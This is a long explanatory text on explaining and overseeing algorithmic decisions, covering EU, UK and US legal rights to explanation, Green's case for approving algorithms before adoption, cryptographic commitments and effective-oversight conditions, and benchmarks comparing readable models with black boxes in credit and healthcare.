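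Such a statement can be true and still useless. In an invented example, the agency averages four scores from 0 to 100, for age, sex, address and payment record, and the operator requires an average of at least 75. An applicant who gets 90 for three of them and 20 for her address averages 72.5 and fails, although 30 for her address would have been enough. Knowing that all four factors count equally doesn't help her see that her address was the problem, or notice that the agency had stored an old one.

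The Vienna court that had to enforce CK's rights appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data get the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate. The court had reason to care about accuracy, since the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK suggested very good creditworthiness, yet the actual assessment had lost her a €10 contract.

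The expert's list would be short for a points score. The hospital could give the 81-year-old woman her points for each input and the threshold, and she could add up the points herself. For a neural network, the list would include thousands of weights that neither she nor her lawyer could interpret.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) chose a standard that doesn't depend on the form of the model. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it, and neither is a detailed account of every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which software can compute exactly for any model by running the model again with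 the altered data.

This standard is easier to use than the expert's list but harder to check. If the company told CK that a different address would have changed her result, she couldn't tell whether it had chosen that change from several to avoid mentioning her age or sex. The expert's list would have allowed the rule to be tested against other people's scores, but it would also have contained data about strangers.

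CK's case also shows that a right to information does not guarantee a remedy. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and its decision became final. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the company had already met its obligation, although the company had provided nothing new since the judgment. When the EU court ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian judgment, the company had still faced no consequences.

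### How courts weigh trade secrets

A company can reasonably object that a full explanation would let competitors copy its model or let applicants learn how to manipulate their scores. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A list of a model's weights could easily meet these conditions. The GDPR's preamble states that access should not harm trade secrets, but that protecting those secrets must not lead to a refusal of all information.

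As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data where that would compromise a business secret. The EU court ruled that national law can't settle the matter in this general way. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret or someone else's personal data must submit the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, concludes that laws and practices that treat trade secrets as automatic grounds for refusing access need revision.

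Under this procedure, the authority can obtain all the information it needs for its work, and its staff must keep what they learn confidential. It can therefore check the formula and the other applicants' scores, while CK receives only the explanation. This may well serve her better than receiving the formula, since the authority has specialists and she does not. But it works only if the authority examines the material with some care, and she cannot tell whether it did.

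### Reasons for decisions that people take

The rights discussed so far apply only to automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A welfare claimant, for example, could ask for one even if a caseworker had considered the system's score carefully before refusing her claim.

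Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the right to an explanation, and only to uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as credit scoring, welfare and emergency triage. A score for patients on a general ward would more likely count as high-risk because it is a medical device, which is a separate category. In that case, the 81-year-old woman would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, whoever decided about her bed.

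US credit law has required reasons for much longer and doesn't distinguish between human and automated decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help. However, the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if the applicant can't tell whether the problem was having lived there too briefly.

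For scoring systems, the commentary accepts several methods of picking the reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average among all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as in this invented case:

| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 15 | 30 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 35 |
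| Shortfall | 10 | 5 |
| Average of all applicants | 27 | 45 |
| Shortfall | 12 | 15 |

Income is the main reason under the first method and credit history under the second. Both are correct because the methods compare the applicant with different groups, just as SHAP credits change with the background sample. The first is probably more useful to an applicant who wants a loan next year, because it shows how he differs from people who got one. An applicant can't tell from the notice which method the lender used.

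In the UK, the change to the law in February 2026 made automated decisions easier to take but kept most of the duties to explain them. Before then, an organisation could take a solely automated decision with significant effects only under a contract, with legal authority or with consent. According to Shoosmiths, those conditions now apply only to decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. For other data, organisations have one less reason to involve a person before the decision. They must still give people meaningful information about the logic, usually within a month of a request, and offer human review afterwards. The regulator can fine organisations that don't, and people who suffer damage can claim compensation.

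Public bodies face a further check even when their decisions are not fully automated. If a person objects to the use of her data for a public task, the body must stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. This requires a review, but the body can review the practice as a whole without reconsidering her case.

### Registers and published audits

Individuals mostly see only their own result, and a single refusal rarely reveals a pattern. Registers are meant to show the public which systems exist. The AI Act provides for an EU database in which providers of certain high-risk systems describe each system's purpose, its inputs and, briefly, its operating logic. Entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public can't read. UK central government departments publish records of their algorithmic tools under a government standard. A bill to require public authorities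 to publish risk assessments and keep a register passed the House of Lords in February 2025, but the law firm Shoosmiths considers it unlikely to progress without government support.

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the software unless an applicant, a regulator or a journalist challenges the result.

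Bovens would count a journalist as a possible forum, and ProPublica acted as one when it alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But the publicity did not oblige the company to disclose its model or answer in detail, so part of the dispute was about a formula that only the company could see. A register entry describing the inputs would have informed the dispute without settling it, since the question was how much each input counted.

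### What applies in October 2026

Part of this law is not yet in effect. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on their classification of systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it before those rules apply. In the US, new California privacy rules will require many businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on loans or healthcare, and to explain its logic on request. The California rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

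| Law | Recipient | What it supplies | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (credit, welfare, courts) | Expert user | Information and the means to intervene | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles (AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices) | Expert user | Information and the means to intervene | From 2 August 2028 |
| FDA exemption | Expert user | Information, as a condition for avoiding device regulation | Statute of 2016, guidance of January 2026 |
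| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Person affected | Information, a right to contest, access to a regulator that can fine | Since May 2018 |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Person affected | The same, with fewer limits on automation | In their present form since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | Information, including on decisions people take | Probably of no use before December 2027 |
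| US adverse-action notices | Loan applicant | Reasons that an applicant can use in a complaint or lawsuit | Now |
| California's rules | Person affected | Information and, in many cases, a right to opt out | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Public and job applicants | Audit results | Enforced since July 2023 |

### Readable models or usable information

None of these laws requires a readable model. Article 13 of the AI Act requires output that users can interpret, but mentions technical means of explaining the output only "where applicable". The FDA's fourth criterion covers complex and proprietary software. The EU court treats even the full formula as an insufficient explanation. Rudin's proposed ban on some black boxes would go well beyond any of these laws.

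The laws still make black boxes harder to use, because the reasons given must be true. Regulation B requires a lender to disclose the factors it actually considered, and the EU court requires a controller to explain the principles it actually applied. A lender can read these off a scorecard, but a neural network requires a second method to find them, and that method may name different factors each time it runs, as happened with Alice's loan application. Neither text specifies how stable or faithful such a method must be. A cautious lender may prefer a simpler model for this reason alone.

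Handing over some readable models as they are would also fail the legal test. A patient who received all 56 graphs of the pneumonia model would learn very little about her own case. She would need the few terms that mattered most for her explained in words. A lender breaks the law if it keeps every line of a five-line scorecard secret, but it may well comply when using a neural network if it truthfully tells an applicant which of her data it used and what would have had to be different for her to get the loan.

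## Control by institutions rather than individual users

A fifth group of researchers thinks that the decisive choices are whether to use a model, what it should predict and who should check it. An organisation makes these choices when it adopts a system, before any expert user reads the model or overrides its output. A lender, for example, can make them all on its own and still explain every refusal truthfully.

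### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a particular output, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a risk score.

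Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen require that staff keep discretion to depart from the output. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but they suggest that overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all other relevant information. These counts don't reliably show how common each approach is, because ten of the documents concern controversial American risk assessments that Green chose to search for.

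He first objects that people can't do what these policies require. He cites studies in which people accepted wrong outputs, overrode correct ones and gained little from explanations. He also takes a reason to expect this from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which is that organisations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the machine. This reasoning applies less to the "broken leg problem", where a doctor knows something that the score has no input for.

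Green's second objection is that nominal oversight makes a faulty tool look safe. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences. In his view, the court should have resolved its doubts about the tool's accuracy and about due process before allowing judges to see the score.

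Oversight policies also shift blame onto the people who operate the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two officers. Yet the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green still holds operators partly responsible, but he would judge them less harshly if their agency should never have used the tool, or if nobody could reasonably have expected them to catch its errors.

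Better overseers would not solve all of these problems. If officers caught every false match, facial recognition would be more effective for surveillance and harder to argue against.

### Evidence and approval before adoption

Green proposes that a government agency pass through two stages before it uses an algorithm. In the first, the agency has to justify the algorithm in writing. He would prohibit some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, but he would not ban all government algorithms or remove human overseers. Whether any other use is justified depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning how well it has done in rigorous tests and how open its code, data and development are to inspection.

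| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Even if the hospital's score passed every test, it would belong in the bottom right cell, because moving a patient means weighing her risk against her wishes and other patients' need for the bed. So the doctors would decide without the score until the hospital had shown that the score helps them.

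To show this, the hospital would have to test the doctors and the score together. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments with lay people, then running experiments with practitioners, and continuing to monitor after adoption. When he wrote, he had found no policy that required such tests before deployment.

The agency has to show both that the algorithm improves decisions and that people can oversee it, and one may be true without the other. Suppose that doctors at a hospital miss 40 of 100 patients who get worse, a risk score alone misses 30, and the doctors using the score miss 35, all with the same number of false alarms. The score helps the doctors, but on balance their overrides miss five more patients than the score alone would, so the hospital can't present its doctors as a safeguard against the score's mistakes.

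In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to describe a proposed surveillance technology to the City Council, which discusses it in an open meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the US procedure for new regulations. An agency announces a draft, takes comments and justifies its final version in light of them, and courts often check whether it responded to the comments. If an approved tool later does harm, an inspector can ask the agency's leaders why they adopted it, as well as the operator why she didn't stop it.

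### Seeing a system without the power to change it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, similarly argued in 2018 that seeing a system does not give people the power to change it, and that disclosure achieves little if nobody has to respond to what it reveals. They also thought that examining only the software was too narrow, because the results depend on the people and institutions around it.

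In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator had set up an external advisory group that had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) criticises disclosure for other reasons. Most people can't read source code, and the code of a machine-learning system shows how it was trained but not the rule it learned. Some rules also have to stay partly secret. A tax office that published how it selects returns for audit, for example, would help people cheat. And even if the office published its rule, a taxpayer couldn't tell whether it had been applied in her case or an official had picked her on a whim. Kroll and colleagues want authorities to be able to prove "procedural regularity",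 meaning that they applied the same announced rules to everyone, without having to reveal the confidential parts of those rules.

### How a cryptographic commitment works

A hypothetical tax office selects returns with a secret scorecard that has three yes-no inputs, each worth 0 to 5 points, and a threshold between 1 and 15. The method of adding up the points and comparing the total with the threshold is public. The office can prove in three steps that it used the same scorecard for everyone. These steps follow the outline of Kroll's protocol in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018).

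1. Before selecting anyone, the office writes down the points and the threshold and runs the text through a hash function. This is a program that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to find another text that gives it. The office publishes the string, which is its commitment to the scorecard.
2. For each taxpayer, the office makes two more commitments in the same way, one to her data and one to the result. It stores them in a public log whose entries nobody can overwrite.
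3. The office adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed scorecard, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the scorecard or the taxpayer.

In the first step, the office adds a long random number to the scorecard's text before hashing it and keeps the number secret. Otherwise, a taxpayer could run all 3,240 possible scorecards of this kind through the hash function and see which one gives the published string.

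If an official later lowers the threshold for one person, the altered scorecard no longer matches the commitment and the check fails. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) calls this property "binding".

A well-known example shows how someone can prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. A woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which is which. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. The tax office would use a more complicated type of proof that doesn't require any questions from the taxpayer. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes this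 type.

In the original protocol, any taxpayer could falsely accuse the office of cheating. The 2018 paper added digital signatures, which let both sides prove who sent what. *ExpProof* (2025) applies the same tools to explanations by committing a company to one model and one set of explanation settings. A lender could then no longer switch to a harmless model during an audit, but it could still choose misleading settings at the start.

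A bad rule can pass all of these checks, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, although they describe further techniques for ruling out certain kinds of discrimination. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code. A wrong entry in the taxpayer's data would also pass the checks unless the taxpayer noticed it.

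For decision support, the proof also covers only part of the process. A hospital could prove that it scored every patient by the same rule, but not that its doctors treated patients with the same score alike. Commitments would still be useful in Green's second stage, where a city council could examine a confidential scorecard in private, approve it and later check that the agency was still using the approved version.

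### Blame and the nearest operator

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described operators of automated systems as "moral crumple zones", a term that fits what happened to the Detroit investigators. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice on the speed sensors briefly cut off the airspeed data, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish objects to a design that expects people to take over at the last moment in an emergency, which they do badly. The EDPS adds that the pilots had too little training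 for such a failure.

Operators may see their role differently from the people who blame them. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, provide a way to tell whether such blame is fair. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

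- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires her to be alert and free to act.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests involved.

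The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this standard, it would be unfair to blame a doctor for missing a wrong score if she had no way to see that it was wrong. Sterz and colleagues base the conditions on argument, not experiments. The conditions are matters of degree, and they leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting.

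The EDPS adopted the four conditions in its 2025 paper but changed the third to "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. Agency is mainly about authority, and a doctor at the end of a 14-hour shift may have full authority to override the score but be too tired to use it. The EDPS deals with fatigue separately, through working hours and time for review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) keeps the original condition and concludes that the work itself should be stimulating and leave overseers some autonomy.

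In 2026 the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turned much of this advice into items that an institution can tick off. Many of them serve one condition in particular:

| Condition | EDPS paper, 2025 | EDPS checklist, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | An interface that hands over control in time to react | Override buttons within easy reach, measured reaction times |
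| Access to information | Explanations, training with examples of system failures | Plain-language reasons, confidence scores |
| Authority and self-control | Enough time for review, no penalty for overriding | Power to halt the whole system without reprisal, a maximum workload per shift |
| Fitting intentions | Clear roles, ethical training, a culture that values oversight | Training in ethical decision-making |

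Other measures check the overseers. A second person can review the first person's decision or, to avoid being influenced by it, assess the case independently at the same time. Organisations can also insert test cases, such as the images of fictional threats used in X-ray screening. After a failure, the checklist requires a search for the underlying causes to avoid scapegoating. The checklist is a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, so a poor result has no consequences of its own.

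The checklist also suggests tracking how often operators override the system and how many errors they detect. As with the Durham police and HART, the override rate alone can't show whether operators are using the system carefully. Test cases help because the organisation knows the right answers. If a hospital inserts 20 wrong scores and the doctors reject 12, they have caught 60% of the inserted errors.

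Another checklist item, recording and analysing every override, could backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that operators who must file a report after each override may accept an output when they can't easily justify rejecting it. Doctors would have less reason to avoid overrides if they also had to justify a sample of the scores they accepted. The checklist already proposes auditing a sample of decisions with different outcomes, for instance 10% of them.

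The EDPS largely agrees with Green on the larger question. In its 2025 paper, it says that overseers can't make up for a fundamentally flawed system, and it calls for institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be used until its faults are dealt with.

### Replies from defenders of human judgement

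Institutions can be at fault too. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff sent out automated debt notices without proper review because managers set volume targets. Giving the institution more control would have given those managers more power. Green would require approval from outside the institution, but an elected body may approve a tool that mainly harms a minority. This is one reason he also wants outright bans.

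The EDPS presents a 2023 proposal by Johann Laux that would instead build distrust into the institution. Supervisors would serve limited terms and decide in groups, organisations would publish tests of how well their oversight works, and people could challenge the results in court. Laux says this would not guarantee risk-free systems.

Approval can also become a formality. A council that has only the agency's own report, and no staff who can test its claims, may approve whatever it receives. Green admits that getting the public to take part effectively is still "an open challenge". He wants agencies to have evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, but he offers procedures to copy without comparable evidence that they keep bad tools out. If the agency retrains the model a year after approval, it will be using a version the council never approved, unless the council has to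 vote again.

No approval process can foresee every case. Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that people are better than machines at judging unusual cases, and warn against dismissing human oversight before it is clear what would make it effective. Green says that a tool which ignores an essential factor should be changed or withdrawn. This works for factors that come up regularly. If doctors often override flags because patients have refused intensive treatment, the hospital should add refusals to the score's inputs. But a patient may have a reason nobody has recorded before, so someone on the ward needs the time to hear it and the authority to act on it.

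## Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Whether a readable model is less accurate than a black box depends on the data, which models are compared, and how one measures the gap. A council or hospital board that insists on a readable model will want to know how much accuracy it loses, if any. If it loses none, Rudin's proposed ban on unnecessary black boxes is easy to defend, and London has no reason to fear that weaker models will harm patients.

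In Babbar and colleagues' intensive-care test, most of XGBoost's lead over falling trees came from using the original measurements, which an additive model can use too. A ward or a bank therefore needs to know how much less accurate the best readable model is than the best black box on its own records, when both can use the same information.

### Breiman's dilemma and Hoadley's scorecard

In 2001 Leo Breiman, the statistician who named the Rashomon effect, described two cultures in his field. One assumed that a simple process, usually a linear one, had produced the data. The other used whatever algorithm predicted best. Breiman preferred the second but saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity, which he called the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

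Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, disagreed with Breiman in a published comment. On one dataset, he had found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data. He then tried to improve his scorecard with small adjustments for overlapping groups of borrowers, but none of them helped. Another Fair Isaac researcher had trained a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception.

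Rudin answered in 2025 that it was the norm, and that Breiman saw a dilemma because he compared black boxes only with linear models and unoptimised trees. Hoadley's evidence is enough to show that complexity doesn't always improve accuracy. But it comes from one company that sold scorecards, and the neural network he beat is more than 25 years old. Rudin also made the bolder claim that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many problems with noisy outcomes "because they can't". She based this claim on a theory about noise.

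### How noise could favour simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how noise, meaning that people with identical inputs can fare differently, leads analysts to simple models:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error less certain. Among 1,000 patients, chance typically moves a true error rate of 5% up or down by about 0.7 percentage points, and a true error rate of 30% by about 1.4.
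2. A flexible model then fits more of the chance patterns in the training records, so it does worse on new patients.
3. The analyst notices this on held-back records and restricts the model, for instance to trees with four levels instead of ten.
4. In this smaller class, a larger share of the models comes close to the best one. This share is called the Rashomon ratio.

Random outcomes also shrink the differences between models. Suppose that one model would be wrong for 2% of patients and another for 10% if the inputs fully determined the outcome. Now let chance reverse 30% of the outcomes, whatever the inputs. A model with an original error rate of e is then wrong for a share of

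$$0.3\,(1-e) + 0.7\,e = 0.3 + 0.4\,e$$

The two error rates become 30.8% and 34%, so the gap falls from 8 percentage points to 3.2. No model, however complex, can have an error rate below 30%.

A further argument suggests that when many models are good, some of them are simple. Models can be drawn as points on a map, where those that make similar predictions are close together and the good ones form a region. The argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. Any circle of radius δ that fits inside the region then contains a simple model, which is good because it lies in the region. If four such circles fit without overlapping, there are at least four good simple models, and a larger region has room for more.

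### What the theorems leave open

Rudin and her co-authors consider the assumption about distance reasonable, because shallow trees approximate deeper ones well and any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree. But that deeper tree may be far too large to read. The argument doesn't guarantee that there is a good model small enough to fit on an index card, so someone still has to look for one.

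The proofs cover particular cases. Rudin's lecture slides, *Many Good Models Leads To…*, list theorems for outcomes that flip at random, with a probability that is either the same for everyone or depends on the inputs. The proof that the Rashomon ratio grows with noise is for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. None of these results covers records that are systematically misleading, like those of the pneumonia patients with asthma.

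"Good" also means within a margin the analyst chooses. With a margin of two points, the simple models on the map may be up to two points worse than the best. The Rashomon ratio compares models only with the best of their own class, so it doesn't measure how far that class falls short of a black box outside it.

Semenova (2024), in *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, notes that finding a good simple model can take considerable expertise. She claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity for "many datasets" in high-stakes fields, which is more careful than saying that there is usually none.

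The theory does predict a trade-off between readability and accuracy when a complicated rule fully determines the outcome. This applies to explaining a black box's predictions, because the same inputs always produce the same prediction. A hospital may therefore find a short scorecard that accurately predicts its patients' outcomes, but no equally short and accurate explanation of its neural network's predictions.

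### Readable models against boosted trees

Rudin and her co-authors most often use an example from FICO (formerly Fair Isaac), which in 2018 released data on about 10,000 loan applicants for a competition to explain black boxes. They say the organisers thought no model could be both readable and accurate on these data. The results below come from a 2022 comparison and are averages over ten test samples. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing would score 0.5.

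| Model | Correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (readable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression (readable) | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

A single tree with seven leaves also got about 72% right. Accuracy varied by about two points from one test sample to another, so the additive model's lead over the boosted trees may be luck, but there is no sign that readability reduced accuracy. The applicants were unusually hard to tell apart, so if the theory is right, this dataset favours simple models.

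Broader comparisons are less one-sided. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets, with 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. There could still be a small average loss of accuracy, or a large loss on a few datasets. Kruschel and colleagues posted a first version in September 2024, so the experiments are older than the journal article.

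In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced a public ranking of models that they keep up to date. They reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. The ranking includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model of the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and a lead of 400 points means that a model should win about 91% of its comparisons. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a page that collects benchmark results, gives these ratings for June 2026. The last column is calculated with the Elo formula.

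| Model | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | 1673 | 91% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1433 | 72% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1375 | 64% |
| EBM (readable) | 1272 | – |
| Random forest | 1171 | 36% |
| Linear or logistic regression (readable) | 962 | 14% |

The best boosted trees beat the best readable model on most tables, so Rudin's claim doesn't hold for every table. She is right that linear models poorly represent readable models in general, because the EBM's lead over them is almost twice LightGBM's lead over the EBM.

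Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, but not by how much. A black box that wins by 0.1 points on seven datasets out of ten gets the same credit as one that wins by ten points. The ratings also come from each model's best configuration, which for the EBM combines many tuned versions. A hospital that wants a single set of curves to read might lose a little more accuracy.

*The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) still treats the trade-off between readability and accuracy as a fact that lenders have to accept. It relies on a 2015 study for the claim that tree ensembles predict better.

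### Pretrained models for tables

Unlike the other models in the ranking, TabPFN is a neural network that its developers train in advance on a huge number of artificial tables, so that it learns how inputs and outcomes tend to be related. A bank gives it the records of past borrowers together with a new application, and it predicts the outcome without further training. There is no scorecard or tree to read, and the prediction depends on all the records supplied.

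In the theory's third step, the analyst simplifies the model because the records are too few and too noisy to support a complex one. A pretrained network brings in knowledge from other tables, so it may be able to stay complex without overfitting.

Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, provide the best test of this in a field with noisy outcomes. They compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, and the best conventional method, the boosted-tree program CatBoost, had 0.750. In side experiments they varied the amount of data and the share of borrowers who defaulted, with all methods on default settings. These are their AUC figures:

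| Data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 borrowers (average of 9 datasets) | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% default (average of 6 larger datasets) | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% default (the same 6 datasets) | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

With 750 borrowers, CatBoost was hardly better than logistic regression, as the theory predicts, and TabPFN-3 beat both. At a default rate of 15%, logistic regression was more than five points behind CatBoost, so a linear model was clearly too simple there. Rudin's "because they can't" now looks too strong, although TabPFN-3 led CatBoost by only 0.014.

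Baesens and colleagues tested no additive model or optimised scorecard, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap a better readable model would close. This is a common omission. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* notes that most benchmark studies focus on general-purpose methods and that guidance on how readable models compare is still limited.

Logistic regression was better at predicting the overall default rate. On average, its prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual rate, whereas TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average. A bank using TabPFN-3 for 10,000 loans would see about 142 more defaults than it had planned for. This would not affect how it ranks applicants, and a standard correction can adjust the probabilities, but only if someone notices the problem.

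Results from other fields are mixed:

- *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets.
- In *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026), TabPFN came first on 42 of 54 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity. Its lead was narrowest on behavioural and social data, which are probably among the noisiest.
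- *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on medical data. TabPFN-3 was ahead on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). XGBoost was ahead on two intensive-care databases, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759).

The intensive-care databases are the closest comparison to the hospital's ward score, and on them the pretrained model was not the strongest competitor, possibly because the databases are large. Baesens and colleagues also found that TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrank as the number of borrowers grew.

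The rankings change quickly. In *Tabular Models Benchmark*, Kalelioğlu (2026) tested 13 models on 19 datasets for a commercial website in October 2026, and several newer pretrained models rated far above TabPFN-3. Logistic regression ranked slightly ahead of XGBoost, whereas the TabArena ranking puts tuned XGBoost more than 400 points ahead of linear models. Because the rankings disagree this much, a hospital can't use any single one to tell how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model. Pretrained models have probably widened the gap between readable models and the most accurate ones on small tables, but it is still unclear by how many points for a good additive model.

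### Images and text

A points score or an additive model is no use on raw images, because a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin thinks neural networks dominate image recognition because its labels aren't noisy. But some image tasks involve predicting an uncertain outcome. A mammogram image more or less determines whether a lump is visible, but not whether the woman will develop cancer within five years, so a simpler model should have a better chance at the second task.

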